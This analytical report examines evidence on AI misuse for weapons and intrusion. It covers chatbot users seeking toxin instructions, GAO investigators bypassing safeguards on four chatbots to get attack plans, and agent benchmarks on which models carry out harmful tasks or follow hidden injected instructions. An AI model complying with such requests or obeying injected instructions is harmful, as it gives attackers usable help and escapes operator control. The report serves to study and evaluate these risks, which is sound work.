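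The accounts leave it unclear how serious the users were. Pearl reads the Journal's article as strongly implying real use. Mediafax's *WSJ: ChatGPT a oferit instrucțiuni despre crearea armelor biologice*, a Romanian summary, reports that people familiar with the exchanges didn't know whether users were really trying to make weapons or testing what the chatbots could do. That doubt may apply only to similar questions put to Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which Mediafax mentions just before. ChatGPT gave detailed instructions for making a toxin to at least one user who wrote something about killing their parents.

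OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, and no federal law required it to. The company told the Journal that it refers queries to the police when it considers them a credible, real-world danger. It also said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and can "identify and disrupt" attempts to obtain harmful biological information, though Pearl takes this wording to be the Journal's paraphrase. The bans are evidence that OpenAI can identify some of these people, but in the cases where ChatGPT gave instructions, OpenAI banned the users only after they had received them.

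Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals also block health researchers. The Decoder adds that OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers. Without seeing the questions and answers, outsiders can't tell whether a stricter setting would have stopped the worst exchanges or mostly frustrated legitimate users.

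It is also unclear whether more people were asking for weapons guidance. OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in 2025, but Digi24 reports that it also built a system that year to identify users who might be trying to develop biological weapons. As with the intrusion counts, better detection may explain part of any rise. ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion requests a day, and nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how many similar users the system missed.

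### Suspects and militants who consulted chatbots

Unlike AI companies, police can search a suspect's devices and home, so they can sometimes compare the chatbot's answers with what the person bought, built or did.

The criminal case closest to CBRN involves a doctor whom Indian authorities arrested in 2025 and accused of plotting to attack crowded areas with a toxin. Inc., citing the Indian Express, reports that officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. He was carrying raw material for the toxin when police caught him, so the plot had apparently gone beyond seeking information. But Inc. doesn't say what ChatGPT told him, and the claim about his history is at best third-hand. As a doctor, he also had scientific training that a novice lacks. Militants in Britain in 2003 and in Germany in 2018 tried to make the same toxin before a chatbot could have helped them. None of these plotters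 used it on anyone.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has collected cases in which extremists in Europe and North America used AI to prepare violence, leaving aside propaganda. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, counts at least eleven such plots since the start of 2025 and sets out to analyse twelve. It opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege the teenager used AI "in the potential planning of an attack" but have released few details. ICCT's total, like the counts of AI-assisted intrusions, doesn't show how much AI helped.

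In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people at her home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small Canadian town. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned an account linked to her over activity related to violence, according to Malay Mail's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026). The company did not tell the police because it saw nothing that pointed to an imminent attack. The case does not establish that ChatGPT helped her carry out the shooting, but it shows that a person can remain dangerous months after a company closes their account, and that a company can misjudge which threats are credible.

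The strongest evidence that militants acted on AI advice in an attack comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. ADF Magazine reports that she found specialised units and internal training had made AI use routine, and that AI had aided attack planning. In one case, fighters from a related faction used AI to learn how to jump trenches on motorcycles. Eighteen of them died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Pearl cites a New York Times account in which the group then carried out a successful attack.

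Pearl objects that a reputable book on motorcycle riding would probably have helped as much. The interviews can't show whether this is true, because there was no comparison group that had only books. They also depend on former members' memories. Still, the former members describe a group that asked, got answers, practised and attacked, which is more than any of the biological accounts contain. Juelich writes that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons.

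| Case | Asked an AI system | Received usable help | Acted on it | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's five biological cases | Yes, about dual-use research | Mostly clerical in one case, fuller in others | Research probably under way in at least two | None reported |
| ChatGPT users | Hundreds | Some, in experts' judgement | Unknown | None reported |
| Indian toxin suspect | Reportedly | Unknown | He made preparations, but any link to AI advice is unknown | None |
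| Tumbler Ridge attacker (conventional) | Activity related to violence | Unknown | Unknown | Eight people killed |
| Boko Haram and related faction (conventional) | Yes | Yes, according to former members | Yes | Yes |

### Terrorists' earlier attempts

Groups with far greater resources than a lone chatbot user have tried to kill large numbers of people with CBRN weapons and mostly failed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars and had recruited scientists, but its nerve-agent attack on the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. The Islamic State once ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City, yet its chemical weapons remained crude. Letters containing a biological agent killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a government weapons researcher had sent them. By contrast, a gunman with no training from a terrorist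 group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016.

Aum's record suggests that knowledge is not the main barrier, since the cult already employed people with scientific knowledge. But they may have been the wrong specialists, and if so, a model that could diagnose their mistakes might have helped. The sender of the 2001 letters had the right expertise and access to secure laboratories. AI could give someone else some of that expertise, but not access to the laboratories.

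These groups may have been serious despite their failures. Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, reports that after the attacks of September 2001, US forces in Afghanistan found writings on chemical and biological warfare, laboratories, videotapes of experiments and evidence of ties to Pakistani nuclear scientists. She argues that these discoveries disproved the idea that al-Qaeda's interest was theoretical or exaggerated. Much of this evidence was uncovered only because of an invasion, so a group can have a real programme even when there is little public evidence of one. Governments have also believed in weapons that didn't exist, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

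Extremists typically adopt technology that is cheap, easy to get and simple to use. Broekaret and Clarke take this description from the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin in their analysis of the Islamic State's use of new technology. Chatbots fit it very well, which helps explain Boko Haram's enthusiasm for them. But a militant who asks a chatbot for the easiest way to kill people has no obvious reason to end up with a biological weapon, which is none of these things.

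### Do few cases mean a low risk?

About four years after ChatGPT's release, nobody is publicly known to have harmed people with a CBRN weapon that AI helped to make. This is some evidence of low risk for attacks that would be frequent if they were easy, but it is nearly useless for judging the risk of an attack that might happen once in a century.

If catastrophic attacks occur independently at a constant average rate, going *n* years without one rules out only rates above about 3/*n* a year, with 95% confidence. Models that outperform most virologists on written tests have been available for less than two years. Even two full years without a catastrophic attack would rule out only rates above about 1.5 a year, and hardly anyone expects attacks that often. Thirty years without one would rule out only rates above about one a decade.

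Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an attack that kills a million people is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that AI doubles it. Expected deaths would rise by 1,000 a year, but the chance of a decade without such an attack would fall only from 99% to 98%. The record after ten years would almost certainly show no such attacks in either case.

If chatbots had made smaller toxin attacks easy for untrained people, and if many of those who asked were serious, some attacks should have led to hospital or court cases by now. Investigators might miss the chatbot's role in a few attacks, but probably not in a large wave of them. No such wave has appeared, which is reasonable evidence that AI-assisted attacks of this kind are uncommon at present.

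The older record, including Aum's failure in the 1990s, could also become a poor guide to what similar groups can do today if these weapons get easier to make. In *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, Hiebert reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributed the limited success of terrorists' biological attacks to the complexity of the weapons. The center's researchers warned in 2024 that advances in genetics and synthetic biology, and laboratories that customers can hire remotely, were changing this.

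But the difficulty of counting rare events doesn't support any particular estimate of the danger. Someone who thinks the risk is high needs evidence that could have shown it to be low. Uplift trials can provide some, and so can counts of earlier stages, because attempts are more common than successes. The most useful count would be of people who consulted a model and then started to obtain materials or do laboratory work. A rise in that number would be a much better warning than a rise in the number of people asking questions, many of whom may only be curious.

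## How often do safeguards stop harmful requests?

Safeguards on commercial AI systems stop many harmful requests, but persistent testers keep getting past them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in May that safeguards were improving, but cited a testing institute that had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. That spring, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, obtained attack-planning information from all four chatbots it tried. In tests of agents, the share of harmful tasks that models carried out ranged from 4% to 83%. These results are compatible because each applies to particular models, requests and testing methods.

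### Why a refusal rate is not a risk estimate

A refusal rate is the share of test requests that a system declines, and it depends heavily on which requests the tester chose. Suppose a model refuses 99% of blatantly harmful requests and 50% of ambiguous ones. Its refusal rate would be about 89% on a test with 80 blatant and 20 ambiguous requests, but about 60% on a test with 20 blatant and 80 ambiguous requests.

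Repeated attempts make it more likely that a harmful request will get through. If 1% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, a person who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of at least one success. After 100 attempts the chance is 63%, and after 300 it is 95%. Real attempts aren't independent. The chance is lower if the model refuses a particular request every time or the provider closes the account, and higher if the person learns from each refusal. A 99% refusal rate could therefore mean good protection against a determined user or hardly any.

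The rate also counts an answer that is wrong, or that repeats an encyclopedia, the same as a working plan. Active Site's laboratory trial showed that an answer does not always help the person who gets it. To estimate risk, a tester would need to know how often people make serious attempts, how often those attempts eventually succeed, and how much the answers add to what those people could have found elsewhere.

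### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about an explosive attack and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that in less than 12 hours, each platform supplied information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Neither scenario involved CBRN weapons or network intrusion, so the results bear only indirectly on those risks.

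The investigators set off safeguards on all four platforms and got past them each time. GAO withheld the prompts and methods and did not say which platform produced which result.

Some of the safeguards worked too late to matter. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, though the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault. A late suspension can prevent the next request, but the user has already read the earlier answers. For example, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT users after they had received instructions for making poisons.

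GAO checked the quality of the answers more thoroughly than most testers did. Its staff did their own research, visited sites and consulted experts, and judged the plans largely viable. They also found mistakes, including inaccurate maps, and for safety reasons they did not test every instruction. According to MeriTalk (2026), the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. The quality of the plans therefore partly reflects the investigators' skill.

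One company's review of GAO's test shows why refusal rates can be hard to interpret. Kevin Walsh, a GAO audit director, described the review in an interview covered by FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The company looked at more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third had received benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful. By that count, the safeguards appear to have worked almost every time, but Walsh replied that his team "got the nefarious information that we were after". The rounded figures could leave out a few harmful answers, or the company and GAO may have judged the same answers differently.

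OpenAI's own review had similar results. OpenAI said that three of ChatGPT's responses fell short of its policies. It also reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused the requests that had led to those three and generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. If the three were among the 325, ChatGPT failed less than 1% of the time by OpenAI's standard. Even so, GAO got information it considered usable. Nobody has independently verified the rerun. It was also an easy test for the newer model because the requests were fixed, whereas a person would have tried something else after a new refusal.

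### What did the companies object to?

The most important objection, from Anthropic, was that GAO had no baseline from ordinary web search and so could not measure uplift. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

That reply doesn't fit well with GAO's own summary, which says that the information "wasn't new" and that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". If the information was already public, the chatbots could mainly help by finding and combining it faster, but GAO did not measure how much time they saved. A second team with a search engine might have needed months or the same 12 hours.

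The companies also questioned what four tests could show. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators ran the experiment once on each platform. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 100%. The scenarios also differed between platforms, so even many more trials of the same design would not have ranked all four. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance, and that the results described one point in time and did not support comparisons among platforms.

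A single success shows that someone can get past a safeguard. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) quotes a letter in which Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system. According to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic also said it could not verify GAO's particular findings and asked for more detail so that it could reproduce them. GAO shared findings with companies that requested them. It had good reason to keep its methods from the public, but outsiders now have to take the results largely on trust.

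OpenAI asked where details in the plans had come from, since investigators had added material of their own. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. GAO's reply addresses whether the chatbot contributed to the plans, but not how much.

All four companies said their products had improved since the test. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, also said that GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones and moderates differently. GAO might therefore have been refused more often with free accounts, but an attacker in the United States could presumably pay for an account too.

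Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the test, said that a terrorist could get "a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack in less than 12 hours. Government investigators did this in the test, and GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The results are good evidence that the safeguards of spring 2026 could fail against skilled and persistent users, but they provide little evidence about how often the safeguards fail or what an ordinary would-be attacker would gain when they do.

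### Benchmarks of harmful agent tasks

GAO pursued four plans at length. Benchmarks cover many more cases in less depth. Researchers write hundreds or thousands of harmful tasks, give them to an agent in an isolated environment, and count how many it carries out.

AgentHarm is one of the older benchmarks for agents. Li and colleagues describe it as having 110 basic tasks, which its designers expanded to 440 by adding variations. The tasks cover 11 kinds of harm, including fraud, cybercrime and disinformation, and each requires an agent to use two to eight of 104 invented tools. In the original results, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 48 to 55% of the harmful tasks when the researchers made no attempt to defeat its safeguards. When they tried to defeat them, it completed 73%, and its refusal rate fell from 49% to 14%.

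Those results are now out of date. In 2026, Li and colleagues gave 50 of the tasks to newer models. GPT-5.4 carried out 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 6%, and ten of the 11 models that finished the test carried out 20% or less. The other, xAI's Grok 4.20, carried out 74%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by only one task, but the gap between Grok and the others is far too large to be chance. The newer models may have learned to refuse harmful tasks in general. They may also have learned to recognise these 50 tasks, since they were public.

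*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, April 2026) is a harder benchmark, with 2,653 tasks in ten categories, such as data theft and destructive actions. Each task has a harmful goal, but the individual steps look legitimate, so an agent has to recognise that together they lead to harm. The researchers wrote more than 8,000 candidate tasks with the help of a language model, ran them in isolated environments and discarded those that did not work. Two other AI models checked the rest, followed by human reviewers. To score an agent, another AI model reads the full record of the agent's actions and decides whether the result was harmful.

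The researchers ran mostly open or openly deployable models inside three agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and passes its commands to the computer. One framework was Anthropic's Claude Code, but the models inside it were Chinese ones such as Qwen, Kimi and GLM. The results are therefore not evidence about Claude. Six models ran in both Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source framework:

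| Model | Harmful tasks carried out in OpenClaw | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 24.1% | 20.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 64.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 63.0% | 65.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 50.0% | 78.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 70.8% | 82.9% |

In Feng and colleagues' tests, the framework strongly affected how often models carried out harmful tasks. Kimi-K2 carried out nearly three times as many in OpenClaw as in Claude Code, while its successor, Kimi-K2.5, carried out more in Claude Code. The percentages imply that each of these models faced about 1,000 tasks, so chance can't explain differences of that size. The paper says the rates were consistently lower in Claude Code than in the other frameworks, but its figures show that three of the six models did worse there. A refusal rate measured in one framework is a poor guide to the same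 model in another, and the user often chooses the framework.

There are two reasons for caution about the high rates. First, the researchers used Qwen3-Coder to help decide which tasks to keep, then tested the same model on those tasks. Its 73.6% rate in Claude Code, which the paper's abstract reports, may be too high because the selection favoured tasks it could run. Second, the scores depend on a single AI judge.

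### Do the benchmarks agree?

In May 2026, Li and colleagues found that four benchmarks' rankings of twelve models agreed no more than expected by chance. The benchmarks test different things, so a model could reasonably do well on one and badly on another. Only AgentHarm tests misuse. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules under pressure to reach a target. Grok 4.20 did worst of the twelve models on AgentHarm and best on AgentDojo.

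The disagreement between the two hijacking benchmarks is harder to explain away. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the hidden instructions in every AgentDojo test and in none of the InjecAgent tests. A developer could therefore describe the same model as defenceless or immune, depending on which result it published. Ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark could hardly help to rank them.

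The measured rate at which Kimi K2.5 carries out harmful tasks varies widely between two misuse benchmarks. In a test by Li and colleagues, it carried out 20% of the AgentHarm tasks. On AgentHazard, it carried out 50% in one framework and 78% in another. Li and colleagues did not compare the two benchmarks, and the comparison is rough because the tasks and judges differed. For the same reason, the gap does not necessarily mean that either benchmark is wrong.

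### What invented tasks leave out

An invented task ends when the agent has used the right tools or produced a result that a judge considers harmful. In AgentHarm the tools are stand-ins, so completing a task doesn't show that the agent's work would succeed against a real system. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined, 34 ran in simplified, isolated environments and only one ran on live systems. None had been checked against records of real incidents.

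A low score can also mean that an agent lacks the skill to complete harmful tasks. Li and colleagues cite researchers who called the apparent safety of some web agents "security by incompetence", because the agents attempted harmful tasks and failed. When developers make such an agent more capable, its score will rise even though it is no more willing to do harm.

Averages across tasks don't show how often an attacker with a particular goal would succeed. In OpenClaw, the model Qwen3-32B carried out 59% of the AgentHazard tasks overall, but 77% of those involving data theft and 19% of those involving extracting an AI system's hidden instructions. Most benchmarks also give a trivial failure the same weight as a serious one. AgentHazard is better in this respect because its judge adds a severity score from 0 to 10.

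These scores also leave out most of what a provider does outside the model. A provider can notice a suspicious pattern over several weeks and close the account, but a benchmark that scores each task on its own doesn't measure the effect of doing so. It also doesn't measure whether people give up after two refusals or try again the next day.

The benchmarks cover intrusion far better than weapons. None of AgentHazard's ten categories concerns CBRN weapons. Li and colleagues list one benchmark with scenarios in biological and chemical security, PropensityBench, but it measures what a model is inclined to do if it has the power, not how the model responds to a user who wants a weapon.

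### The same request from a tester and an intruder

A security tester might ask an agent to list the company's computers that lack the latest security updates, so that colleagues can install them. An intruder who has got into the network could ask for the same list in exactly the same words to decide where to go next, and the correct answer would be the same. The difference is that the tester has the company's permission, which the request doesn't show.

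Safeguards face a dual-use problem because the same information can serve legitimate and harmful purposes. According to FedScoop, OpenAI's published rules require its models to refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate in another context. The rule is sensible, but a short technical request may contain no evidence of intent. The model then has to either help both legitimate and malicious users or refuse both.

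Stricter filters therefore block more legitimate work, and the cost can be large because legitimate users are so much more numerous. Take an invented service that receives a million security questions a month, of which 1,000 come from intruders:

| Filter | Intruders' requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate: catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of others | 900 | 19,980 |
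| Strict: catches 99% and wrongly blocks 10% | 990 | 99,900 |

Even with the moderate filter, about 96% of the blocked requests are legitimate. The strict filter stops 90 more harmful requests but also blocks nearly 80,000 more legitimate ones. That might be justified for requests that could contribute to mass deaths, but it almost certainly isn't for requests for a list of missing updates, because some of the blocked users would have been fixing the weaknesses that intruders exploit.

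To choose between such filters, a developer needs to know how often each one misses harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones, but researchers often measure only one of these rates. Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 40 agent benchmarks recorded only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score on them. Only one of the 40 tested explicitly for wrongful refusals. A published accuracy figure may not provide both rates either. For example, the 96% accuracy of Anthropic's nuclear filter doesn't show how many of the errors were dangerous questions it missed and how many were harmless questions it flagged.

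Safeguards can also block legitimate users. In RAND's trial of chatbots, half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, although they had permission to attack the practice systems. This figure is a share of people, not requests, so it can't be compared with the rates in the table.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by checking the customer instead of the request, as Anthropic does when it lifts filters for vetted partners. This helps established security firms more than a lone administrator at a small company, who may have no easy way to prove what the work is for. Testers and intruders blocked by the filters can also switch to open-weight models. In July 2026, the best of these were only months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

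## How could evaluators measure realistic misuse?

Evaluators could measure realistic misuse by having novices attempt a safe version of the hardest part of a harmful project, some with an AI agent and some without, and by also running the agent alone. No published study appears to have done all of this. RAND's earlier trial and Active Site's laboratory trial gave novices chatbots rather than agents, and RAND's later test used an agent but no novices. The necessary methods exist in separate studies, but combining them is difficult, mainly because it would require many participants and models change quickly.

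### Starting from an attacker

A model can give decisive help to one attacker and none to another, so a test needs to specify the attacker and the harm. CSIS recommends specifying the harmful outcome, the actor, and the expertise, money, equipment and access that the actor already has. For example, a test could specify "a novice with a laptop who wants a small company's customer records" instead of "a malicious user", which is too vague to test.

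Developers' thresholds for intrusion mostly concern models that help people with little expertise or carry out attacks with no person involved. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. Evaluators can't learn how much a model would help these groups by testing novices.

Real attackers don't volunteer for trials, so researchers recruit students or professionals, whose motives differ. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One interviewee, at an AI company, thought that someone who had never used generative AI would gain little from it at first but might succeed after six months of learning. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether to measure what novices can do with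 a model now or what they could do once they were used to it. Active Site gave its participants four hours of training, which suits the first aim better.

### Finding the step that stops most people

The evaluators then divide the project into steps, each with an end point that they can observe. As with the stages of an intrusion, the chance of completing a project with four steps is the product of the steps' success rates, each conditional on the steps before it:

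P = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄

For example, s₃ is the share of people who complete step 3 among those who have already completed steps 1 and 2. Here is an invented case:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.6% |
| AI makes step 2 certain | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5% |
| AI helps with step 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10.8% |

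In both cases AI adds 20 percentage points to the success rate of one step. This raises the overall success rate by a quarter at step 2 but triples it at step 3, the limiting step, where most attempts fail. A model could get a perfect score on a benchmark of step 2 and still add little to the danger.

Specialists can suggest which step is limiting, but they may be wrong, as Active Site's researchers were about how hard it would be to assemble DNA. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need larger pilot studies to estimate success rates. A pilot with 20 people has about a one in four chance of recording no successes if the true success rate is 6.6%.

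The multiplication also gives wrong results in several situations, most importantly when people can easily repeat a step. If someone can make ten independent attempts at step 3, the chance of passing it rises from 10% to 65%, and the chance of completing the project rises from 3.6% to 23%. Step 4 is now the limiting step, and AI that tripled the success rate of each attempt at step 3 would raise the chance of completing the project only from 23% to 35%. Retries matter a great deal for intrusion, where an agent can often try again within minutes, whereas a failed laboratory attempt may take weeks and use up scarce materials.

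When AI helps with one step, the success rates at later steps may also change. If AI gets weaker participants through step 3, a larger share may fail at step 4. If the success rate at step 4 fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the overall rate in the last row of the table would be 6.5%, not 10.8%.

Researchers can't safely multiply success rates from separate studies to estimate how many people would complete every step. Imagine that half of a group are skilled and pass each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average success rate for each step is 50%, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But 41% would actually pass both, because mostly the same people pass each step. To measure the combined rate, evaluators have to follow the same people through the steps in order.

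Finally, an attacker may find a way around the limiting step, for instance by buying something instead of making it. One researcher Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

### A safe task, with the rules fixed in advance

A stand-in task should be difficult for the same reason as the real step, but produce nothing dangerous. Such tasks are fairly easy to design for intrusion, because breaking into a simulated network takes much the same commands as breaking into a real one. They are harder to design for biology. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task as people with only the internet. If the limiting step is manual work, even a large odds ratio for writing protocols is weak evidence of the risk.

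Researchers then assign participants to groups at random, so that skill and motivation differ between the groups only by chance. In Active Site's trial, an independent statistician drew the groups at a time fixed in advance, using numbers from a public randomness service, so nobody could redraw the groups until they got a convenient result. Participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they try, but the people who assess the results don't need to know who had it. Active Site's staff mixed samples from both groups before assessing them.

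The control group may cheat by using AI. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops and letting them admit to cheating at the end without losing their pay. Bonuses for success make participants behave more like motivated attackers, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

Evaluators have to set a measurable success criterion before anyone sees the results. If researchers compare the groups on 20 independent measures and AI has no effect on any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test for significance. Unexpected problems sometimes force evaluators to change the criterion later. Hong and colleagues changed the standard for one task after the sessions had ended, but before they knew which group had produced which samples, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour one group. They disclosed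 the change.

### Four groups instead of two

A trial that compares people with and without a chatbot can't show what an agent adds. Four groups could:

| Group | What a comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Novice with the internet only | How well people do without the AI system |
| Novice with a chatbot | Compared with internet only: the value of advice |
| Novice with an agent | Compared with the chatbot: the value of having AI do some of the work |
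| Agent alone | Compared with the novice and agent: what the novice adds or gets in the way of |

All three AI groups should use the same version of the same model, which RAND's two studies did not.

Suppose the success rates were 10%, 15%, 40% and 55%, in the order of the table. Advice would have added 5 percentage points and the agent's ability to act another 25, while the novice's involvement would have lowered the success rate by 15 points. A safeguard that only made the model explain less would then miss most of the danger. If the agent alone had instead succeeded only 5% of the time, the novice would be contributing something important, and researchers could study the recordings to find out what.

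For the agent-alone group, researchers run the same agent repeatedly, starting each run with a fixed instruction that contains no expertise. These runs are inexpensive, but a hundred of them measure one system's reliability and can't represent the variety of a hundred people. In a laboratory trial, an agent that doesn't control the equipment can do only the computer-based part of the work. For a harmless task, a trained technician could follow the agent's instructions exactly as written, so that a failure would point to bad advice more than to poor laboratory technique.

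A developer may change its model in the middle of a study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that what appeared to be the same model had begun to refuse more requests while an experiment was being planned, and the earlier version was no longer available. Researchers need the developer to keep one version fixed. Active Site instead chose to add new models, including GPT-5, as they came out. Everyone in the AI group got them at the same time, so the comparison stayed fair, but the result applies to a changing collection of models.

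### How many people would it take?

In Active Site's trial, 6.6% of the people without models completed the core tasks. Suppose that researchers want to detect a doubling, to 13.2%. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

- *n* is the number of people in each group.
- *p* is the expected success rate with AI (0.132), and *q* is the rate without it (0.066).
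- *z₁* sets the risk of a false alarm. It is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, which allows for AI either helping or hurting.
- *z₂* sets the chance of detecting a real effect, called the power. It is 0.84 for 80% power.
- The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance.
- The bottom line is the square of the difference that the researchers want to detect, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people.

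With these values, (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.176, and the denominator is 0.00436. This gives about 317 people per group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had.

The four-group design needs more participants because it has three groups of people and three comparisons between them. A simple correction for testing three comparisons raises the number needed to about 424 per group, or nearly 1,300 people in total. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter 0.5% significance threshold for new claims, which would require about 540 people per group even for a single comparison. Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median had 110 participants and only three had more than 1,000.

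Researchers can use fewer participants if they test the limiting step directly. In the invented four-step project, AI help with step 3 raised the overall success rate from 3.6% to 10.8%, and a trial of the whole project would need about 199 people per group to detect that. If the researchers gave everyone the finished results of steps 1 and 2 and tested only step 3, they would need about 59 people per group to detect a rise from 10% to 30%. But some of those people would never have reached step 3 by themselves, so their success rate might be lower than that of people who could. A smaller trial of the whole project could check for this.

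### Intrusion against someone who fights back

AISI's ranges have lacked active defenders. Human defenders are expensive and vary in skill, but AI agents could do some of the defending. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent on the same simulated networks with and without defending agents, which strengthened the machines, watched for intruders and responded to them. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the best defence cut the attacker's success rate from 100% to zero. In a military-style scenario, the attacker went from taking over all 16 machines to taking over none. The defence was less effective in a simulated company, but the attacker still took three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines.

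The company scenario also shows why evaluators should measure detection and prevention separately. A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one. But the smaller model failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. A test that recorded only time to detection would have ranked the smaller model first.

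Independent researchers need to repeat these tests, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues include staff of the firm that supplied the military and company scenarios. The defenders could also change the machines' settings at once without worrying about interrupting anyone's work, which many real security teams cannot do. To learn which part of the defence matters, evaluators could test strengthened machines without a defender, then with a defender who can only watch, then with one who can respond.

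Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that such ranges will stay difficult because defenders improve along with attackers. Improving defenders help keep a test from becoming too easy, but they make its scores harder to interpret. If both sides get better, an attacker's success rate may stay at 30% for years while organisations without AI defenders become much more vulnerable. Evaluators should therefore keep at least one defence unchanged from year to year, such as ordinary security software with no one watching it, and report results for each defence separately.

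The networks should also be new to the agent. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' tests, agents sometimes looked up published solutions. They also report from earlier work that success rates on one common type of capture-the-flag challenge rose from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. Familiarity with the challenges may explain some of that rise. Evaluators can build several networks of similar difficulty, assign them at random across the four groups, and retire each one once its solution could have leaked.

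### What an attack costs

A success rate does not measure what the attacker spent. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that evaluators measure how much AI reduces the cost of each stage of an attack. They compared this to how economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

The basket in their framework contains seven types of typical attack, including phishing and malware, drawn from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and from records of other incidents. For each type, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages attackers find hardest. They considered time, human effort, specialised knowledge, and the difficulty of repeating the attack on many targets. They then designed tests of those stages and proposed combining the savings into one "cost differential score", with more weight on common or serious attacks.

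Rodriguez and colleagues also wrote 50 new challenges. Some require the agent to avoid detection by security software, an ability they say other evaluations often overlook. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model they tested, solved 12 of the 50 but none of the 12 hardest. That result is now out of date, but the method can be used to test other models.

A single score for the time an agent saves can mislead, depending on how evaluators combine the savings from each stage. Suppose an intruder needs 10 hours to survey a target, 40 to get in and 20 to find the data, and an agent cuts these to 1, 30 and 5. The average saving per stage is 63%, but the total falls by only 49%, from 70 hours to 36, because the agent helps least with the longest stage. Publishing the time for each stage beside the score would let readers see this.

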